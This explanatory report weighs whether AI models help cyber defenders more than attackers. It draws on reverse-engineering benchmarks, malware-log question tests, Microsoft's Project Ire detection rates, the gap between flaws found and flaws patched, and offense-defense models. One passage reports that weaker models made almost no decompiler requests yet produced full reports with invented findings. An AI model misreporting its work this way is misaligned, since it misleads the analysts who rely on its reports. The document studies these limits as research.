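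| Average score out of 7 | Remote-access server | Encrypted file manager |
|---|---|---|
| Top 10 people | 6.7 | 5.5 |
| Middle 28 people | 4.2 | 3.3 |
| Bottom 10 people | 1.7 | 0.7 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 6.8 | 6.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6.6 | 6.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 6.6 | 6.2 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 3.2 | 3.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.2 | 3.2 |

A model passed if the researchers could rule out that it was more than one point worse than the top group. Each point stood for one fact about the program, such as which encryption algorithm it uses. Only GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3 passed on both programs. They took about 11 minutes per program on average, while the top people took 75 minutes on the server and 47 on the file manager. Experts had gained little from the models of 2024, so this is a large change in two years.

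The weaker models' failures could mislead an analyst. In 12 of the 17 runs that scored zero, the model made at most two useful requests to the decompiler but still produced a full report with invented findings. Sometimes the models had trouble using the tools. When the researchers gave Gemma 4, which can run on a single graphics processor, all of the server's decompiled code at once, its score rose from 3.2 to 6.8. If that held for real malware, teams could analyze sensitive files on their own hardware. However, no model made a comparable jump to the top group's level on the file manager.

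Two programs of fewer than 500 lines each are a narrow basis for claims about reverse engineering in general, and neither is malware. Their source code was public before some of the models finished training, so those models may have seen it, but the scoring rubric and the model solutions were not public.

Program size is a further limit, because the best models jumped around the program, read nearly all of it and kept it in their context window, the text that a model can take into account at one time. On the server program, only about 8% of their function views were return visits, compared with about 86% for the top people. This approach works if the whole program fits in the window. Doria and colleagues decompiled 4,000 real programs and found that even a window of one million tokens was too small for 1.9% of Linux system programs and 39.1% of Windows applications. For those, a model would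 have to choose what to read and keep notes on it. The decompiler let the models keep notes by renaming functions and adding comments, but the best ones never did.

Newer models may handle this better, and all nine are older than the GPT-6 models that broke into AISI's hardest range. But the research literature has not yet shown that the tools are dependable. *Potential and Challenges of Large Language Models for Reverse Engineering* (Hu, Fu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 48 peer-reviewed papers published up to July 2026, still reports regular problems with invented output, results that are hard to reproduce, and explanations only loosely tied to the machine code.

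### Questions about real malware

For the benchmark *CyberSOCEval* (Deason, Bali and colleagues, 2025), researchers at Meta and the security company CrowdStrike ran real ransomware, password stealers and other malware on an isolated Windows machine and gave models the logs. The models then answered 609 multiple-choice questions, many with several correct options. They got between 23% and 34% right, compared with about 0.6% for random guessing.

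These scores look worse than they are, because a model got credit for a question only if it chose every correct option and no wrong ones. Deason and colleagues compare the models with guessing, not with analysts, so it is unclear whether a person would score above or below 34%. Models that reason at length before answering did not have the large advantage they have in mathematics and coding. The researchers tentatively attribute this to a lack of training on security work. Cutting the logs down to their essential fields made almost no difference, so the length of the logs was probably not the main obstacle.

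A second part of the benchmark tested threat intelligence, with 588 questions about 45 reports. Models scored between 43% and 53% when they saw the reports as page images, and 5 to 10 percentage points higher when they got the extracted text. The malware scores include an October 2025 correction, made after Microsoft staff found a bug in the benchmark's code. The tests didn't include GPT-5 or Claude 4, which came out after the research was finished, so the scores reflect the models available in early to mid-2025.

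### Precision and recall in Project Ire

An antivirus company needs to decide whether an unknown file is malicious, a task that is harder to grade than answering questions about a log. Microsoft tested Project Ire on this task and reported its precision and recall. Precision is the share of flagged files that are malicious, and recall is the share of malicious files that the system flags. Both are needed because a system can have high precision while missing most malware, or reach perfect recall by flagging every file and raising many false alarms.

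| Test set | Precision | Recall | False-positive rate | Per 1,000 malicious files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public Windows drivers | 0.98 | 0.83 | 2% | 830 caught, 170 missed, about 17 false alarms |
| Nearly 4,000 hard files | 0.89 | 0.26 | 4% | 260 caught, 740 missed, about 32 false alarms |

The last column follows from precision and recall. In the second test, 260 correct flags at a precision of 0.89 imply about 292 flags in total, 32 of them wrong.

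The drivers came from a public collection of known malicious files and from Windows Update. The hard files are much closer to an analyst's real work, because none of Microsoft's other automated systems could classify them at the time, human experts were due to review them, and all were newer than the models' training data. Project Ire worked on them without help, and Microsoft called its overall performance moderate.

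A flag from Project Ire was therefore good evidence that a file was malicious, but the lack of a flag was almost no evidence that it was safe. Microsoft's rates imply that slightly more than half of the hard files were malicious, as were roughly half of the files Project Ire did not flag. Experts would still have had to examine all the unflagged files, about five-sixths of the queue. The system could save them time on the flagged files, since it produces a report with evidence for each file. For one sample from an advanced attacker, Project Ire was the first at Microsoft, human or machine, to make a strong enough case to justify automatic blocking.

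The test may also have slightly undercounted the agent's successes. According to Help Net Security's *Project Ire*, Mike Walker, a Microsoft research manager, said the agent had contradicted a human expert in several cases and turned out to be right. Microsoft did not publish how often the expert was right instead.

Precision also depends on how common malware is among the files. If only one file in 100 were malicious and Project Ire kept the same recall and false-positive rate as on the hard files, it would catch 26 of the 100 malicious files in a set of 10,000 and wrongly flag 396 of the 9,900 harmless ones. Its precision would fall from 89% to about 6%. Microsoft's antivirus software runs on more than a billion devices, where most files are harmless, so a system with these error rates would be useful there only after other tools had filtered out nearly all the harmless files.

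## Do better analysis tools change the overall balance?

The best models of 2026 matched skilled reverse engineers on two small programs in a fraction of the time. Gains like this would shift the balance toward defenders only if analysis is a large part of defenders' work and attackers gain less from the same models than defenders do.

### How much of the work is analysis

Speeding up analysis can save at most the time analysis takes. Suppose a company needs 100 hours to get from the first alert to containment, the point at which an intruder can do no further damage. If analysis takes 10 of those hours, a tool that makes it ten times faster saves 9 hours, and containment still takes 91. If analysis takes 60 hours, the same tool saves 54, and containment takes 46.

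The example understates the gain if cases wait in a queue for an analyst, because finishing one case sooner also shortens the wait for every case behind it. But a manager who must approve shutting down a server doesn't necessarily decide faster because someone understood the malware sooner.

The slow step in dealing with software flaws is fixing them. The credit-rating firm Moody's found that organizations took a median of 87 days to patch flaws that attackers were known to exploit, and 107 days to patch others (Poireault, 2026, *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds*). The data is from February 2026, before much of the recent surge in discoveries. Attackers are much faster, exploiting high-severity flaws within three days on average in the third quarter of 2026, according to the security company Rapid7 (Townsend, 2026, *High-Severity Flaws Exploited in Three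 Days as Ransomware Dominates Q3*). The two figures cover different sets of flaws, but saving a day of analysis would do little to close a gap of this size.

Anthropic's Project Glasswing shows how far repair can fall behind discovery. Since April 2026, the project has given selected organizations access to Anthropic's Mythos models to find flaws in important software. Anthropic also scans open-source projects itself and reports what it finds to their maintainers, the people who look after the code. On a public dashboard, Anthropic (2026) gives these totals for November 2:

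| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidate flaws found by the models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

By Anthropic's count, maintainers had released patches for 629 findings, about 12% of those reported. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) gives a lower count from the security firm VulnCheck, with 217 findings fixed and another 4,866 reported to maintainers. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains that Anthropic counts every fix a maintainer has released, even if the maintainer never replied to the report, while VulnCheck counted only entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger. Anthropic's count is probably the better measure of how many flaws have been fixed, but neither count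 shows how many users have installed the patches.

Many of the reports were also recent. According to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), the ledger grew from 2,736 findings on September 8 to 7,349 on November 2, so maintainers had probably had less than two months to deal with most of them. But only 15 more entries were marked "fixed" over the same period.

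The ledger also leaves out flaws that Glasswing's partners find and fix in their own products. In an earlier update on the project, Anthropic reported that one release from Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times the usual number of patches, and that Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and Anthropic sells the models, so both have an interest in how people read these numbers. Still, large companies with paid engineers can plausibly handle many more reports than volunteers can.

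The number of people available to check findings is another limit. In October, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) described human validation as the bottleneck. The service lets maintainers request scans and check the results themselves, which moves some of that work onto them. According to VulnCheck, the maintainer of curl, a widely used data-transfer tool, received 34 reports from Anthropic. He rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities, rated six as low severity and had yet to assess the other nine.

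AI can write patches too, but someone still has to check them. Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet tested ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on six serious, complex flaws in *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*. They counted a patch as successful only if it blocked every known way to exploit the flaw and didn't wrongly change how the program behaved. Few patches met this standard. Some fixed only part of the vulnerable code or passed the tests without removing the cause, much like the faulty patches in DARPA's challenge. The researchers chose difficult cases, and newer models may do better.

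However, defenders don't have to fix everything at once. *What exploited vulnerabilities have in common* (Tsarfaty and Begam, 2026) found that attackers concentrate on a small, high-impact subset of flaws. Analysis tools could therefore help a good deal by identifying the few urgent patches, even if each patch takes just as long to install.

### Shared tools and uneven adoption

Attackers also need reverse engineering. They can compare a program before and after a security update, work out what the developers changed, and attack people who have not yet installed the update. A model that explains compiled code speeds this up, which makes slow patching more dangerous. Novice attackers could gain as much as the novices in the NDSS experiment. Malware authors also adapt to AI analysis, so gains measured on today's malware may not last.

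Google expected defenders to gain more anyway because so many of them have no security expertise. But to benefit, these organizations have to adopt the tools or have someone do it for them. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, doubt that this will happen quickly. They describe "trailing-edge organizations," which rely on old software, employ few security staff and install updates late. They cite UK government figures showing that only 32% of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks, 40% used two-factor authentication, and 19% had given staff any security training in the past year.

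Murphy and Stone argue that many such organizations have been spared because there are too few skilled attackers to go after every vulnerable target. An attack is worthwhile only if the expected return exceeds the cost. To use invented figures, a break-in that brings in $1,000 on average isn't worth attempting if it takes $5,000 of an expert's time, but it is if AI can do the work for $200 of computing. AI can therefore make a company a target even if its defenses haven't changed. Companies tend to raise their security spending sharply only after a successful attack, so Murphy and Stone expect much of the improvement to come after substantial damage.

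These companies get some protection without any effort. Murphy and Stone accept that people who use Apple's devices or Google's infrastructure benefit from Apple's and Google's investments. But many businesses also run their own software, which no supplier will fix for them. Google's argument is weaker where each customer has to act than where a supplier can improve security for all its customers at once.

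Large organizations may also gain more because, as an article in Lawfare argues, their larger networks give them more data, which tends to improve the performance of AI models. The article argues that AI automation will probably have the least transformative effect when state-backed attackers go after large, well-funded targets. If so, AI could widen the digital divide that the NCSC predicted.

### Acting on live systems

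In September 2026, Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, argued that defenders can't use AI as freely as attackers. His starting point, Martin reports, was that an attacker's tool gets a clear signal of success when an exploit works or the malware contacts its operator, and automated systems handle such signals well. Defensive work often has no equivalent, because a quiet network may be secure or may contain an intruder nobody has noticed.

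Mistakes also hurt defenders more than attackers, because defenders work on the systems they are trying to protect. A failed attack may achieve nothing, but a faulty patch can cut off remote access for a whole company, and a bad firewall rule can stop part of its business. Chismon concluded that a person has to weigh each defensive action and take responsibility for it. This limits how much time an organization can save by giving the work to agents.

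Chismon recommended starting with low-risk uses, such as having AI summarize threat intelligence for analysts. These summaries can contain errors, as Google's tests showed, but an analyst can catch the errors before they affect live systems. For riskier uses, the NCSC's framework is based on an action's reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. By these criteria, disconnecting one employee's laptop is easier to justify automating than changing the rules for an entire network.

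Chismon's argument applies more to what an organization does with the results of malware analysis than to the analysis itself, which analysts can do on a copy of the file. Mistakes can hurt attackers too, because a failed attempt can set off an alarm and reveal their tools. The NCSC hopes to loosen the constraint on defenders with agents that, according to Computer Weekly, would find weaknesses and defend against them without necessarily needing human intervention. Chismon acknowledged that making such actions safe is an unsolved problem, and advised organizations to keep improving their security by traditional means.

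A contest between AI agents shows how much the need to keep systems running can matter. In *Cybersecurity AI* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2025), two teams at a time received identical vulnerable machines on a hacking practice platform. Each team used one agent to protect its own machine and another to attack its opponent's, all running on Claude Sonnet 4. The 23 matches lasted 15 minutes each and produced 46 attack results and 46 defense results.

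| Result | Share of 46 |
|---|---|
| Attacker gained initial access | 28.3% |
| Defender patched at least one flaw | 54.3% |
| Defender patched a flaw and kept services fully available | 23.9% |
| Defender did both and the opponent never got in | 15.2% |

Defenders had a statistically significant lead over attackers when any patch counted as a success. Under both stricter standards, defenders succeeded less often than attackers, but the difference was not statistically significant.

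Balassone and colleagues present this as evidence against the claim that AI favors attackers. It is weak evidence for either side, because a test with 46 results could easily miss a moderate difference. The conditions were also unequal, since the defending agents started with administrator access to their machines while the attacking agents got only a network address. On the strictest measure, a defender that patched nothing failed even if nobody broke in, so a failed defense did not always mean a successful attack.

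### When both sides invest more

Even if AI helps both sides equally, the balance can shift. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) shows why with a simple model of zero-days. Suppose a system has N flaws, and the attacker finds A of them and the defender finds D, each at random. A and D here measure the effort each side makes, not the effort it needs to succeed. The defender has a D/N chance of also finding any given flaw the attacker finds. If the defender fixes everything it finds, the attacker is left with A × (1 − D/N) usable flaws on average.

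If both sides find the same number of flaws, x, out of N, the attacker has x × (1 − x/N) that the defender hasn't found. This number rises until each side finds half the flaws, then falls to zero when each finds them all. When both sides find only a few flaws, they rarely find the same ones, so the defender misses most of the attacker's discoveries. The defender misses few of them once both sides have found nearly all the flaws. In this model, the surge in zero-day attacks that some commentators predicted could be followed by the improvement that Google predicted.

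The Glasswing figures are a reason to add repair to the model. Suppose that, of the flaws defenders find, they fix only a share f before an attacker can use them. The attacker is then left with x × (1 − f × x/N) flaws. The table assumes a system with ten flaws.

| Flaws found by each side | Left to the attacker if defenders fix all they find | Left if they fix 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
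| 2 | 1.60 | 1.88 |
| 5 | 2.50 | 4.25 |
| 8 | 1.60 | 6.08 |
| 10 | 0 | 7.00 |

If defenders fix less than half of the flaws they find (f < 0.5), the number of usable flaws keeps rising until both sides have found them all, and the balance never turns in the defenders' favor. The 12% of Glasswing reports patched so far is not an estimate of f, because maintainers may fix many of the others before anyone attacks them. But in this extended model, better discovery tools alone can't guarantee that defenders eventually benefit.

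Garfinkel and Dafoe also considered what would happen if automated tools tended to find the same flaws. This would favor defenders, because fewer of the attackers' discoveries would be secret. VulnCheck counted two duplicates in Anthropic's ledger in September and 1,670 in November. The increase may be a sign of such overlap, though some duplicates could be repeats among Anthropic's own findings. But overlap makes an unfixed flaw more dangerous, since an attacker with a similar tool is more likely to find it.

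They concluded that the short-term effect of automated discovery is ambiguous. In the long run, they expected it to favor defense decisively if defenders could find a large majority of their flaws faster than developers introduced new ones. That condition is harder to meet if AI also leads developers to produce more software, as Google expected. Murphy and Stone add that this kind of analysis assumes defenders invest in response to the threat, which many trailing-edge organizations do not do.

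*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025), by a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, collects nine arguments that attackers have the advantage and nine that defenders do, and considers how AI might affect each one. Defenders shape their own networks and can observe what happens on them, but attackers choose the target and the moment. Defenders also have to keep systems reliable and deal with more bureaucracy, which fits Chismon's argument.

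Lohn listed 44 ways in which AI could affect cyber conflict and concluded that no single answer covers them all. As Murphy and Stone summarize his findings, AI will probably give defenders more products to protect, and more complex ones. It may also speed up the discovery of flaws and help people design systems with fewer of them. Lohn called his assessments preliminary and uncertain. He pointed out that the balance can refer to spending, damage, or inconvenience, so defenders could suffer less damage and still have to spend more to prevent it.

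Others expect attackers to benefit more. *Tipping the Scales* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, argued that AI had traditionally helped defenders but that the newest models might disproportionately empower attackers, partly because the best models were becoming more expensive to run. However, high costs can also hold attackers back. Moody's analysts thought that computing costs and restricted access were limiting large autonomous campaigns, though probably only temporarily.

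### Flaws, exploitation and attacks in 2026

VulnCheck counted 93,450 newly published flaws in 2026 by November 9. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) put the total above 100,000 by mid-November, more than twice the figure for all of 2025. It also reported VulnCheck's finding that the share of flaws attackers exploit had stayed near 1.4%.

When the share of flaws that attackers exploit holds steady as the total grows, they exploit more flaws. At 1.4%, attackers would exploit 700 of 50,000 flaws but 1,400 of 100,000. The steady share is slightly surprising, because it should have fallen if AI had mostly added flaws of little use to attackers. Attackers had exploited 2 of the 442 flaws credited to Anthropic that VulnCheck tracked, compared with about six at the general rate. That fits better with AI mostly adding flaws of little use, but the numbers are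 small and attackers may still exploit others.

More exploited flaws don't necessarily mean more attacks, because attackers can use one flaw thousands of times and another only once. In September, Martin reported that software makers were issuing patches at record rates but that observers had not yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. Rapid7 identified AI use in just 8% of the incidents it tracked in the third quarter, although investigators can't always tell whether an attacker used AI. In late November, after both reports, the NCSC announced a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks.

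The lack of a comparable rise fits Google's thesis, but it also fits a simpler explanation, that attackers had little need for new flaws because old ones and stolen passwords were enough. Slow patching makes it hard to tell the two explanations apart so soon. Microsoft released fixes for more than 1,400 flaws in October, and if organizations install them at the median pace that Moody's found for flaws with no known exploitation, half will still not be installed in late January 2027.
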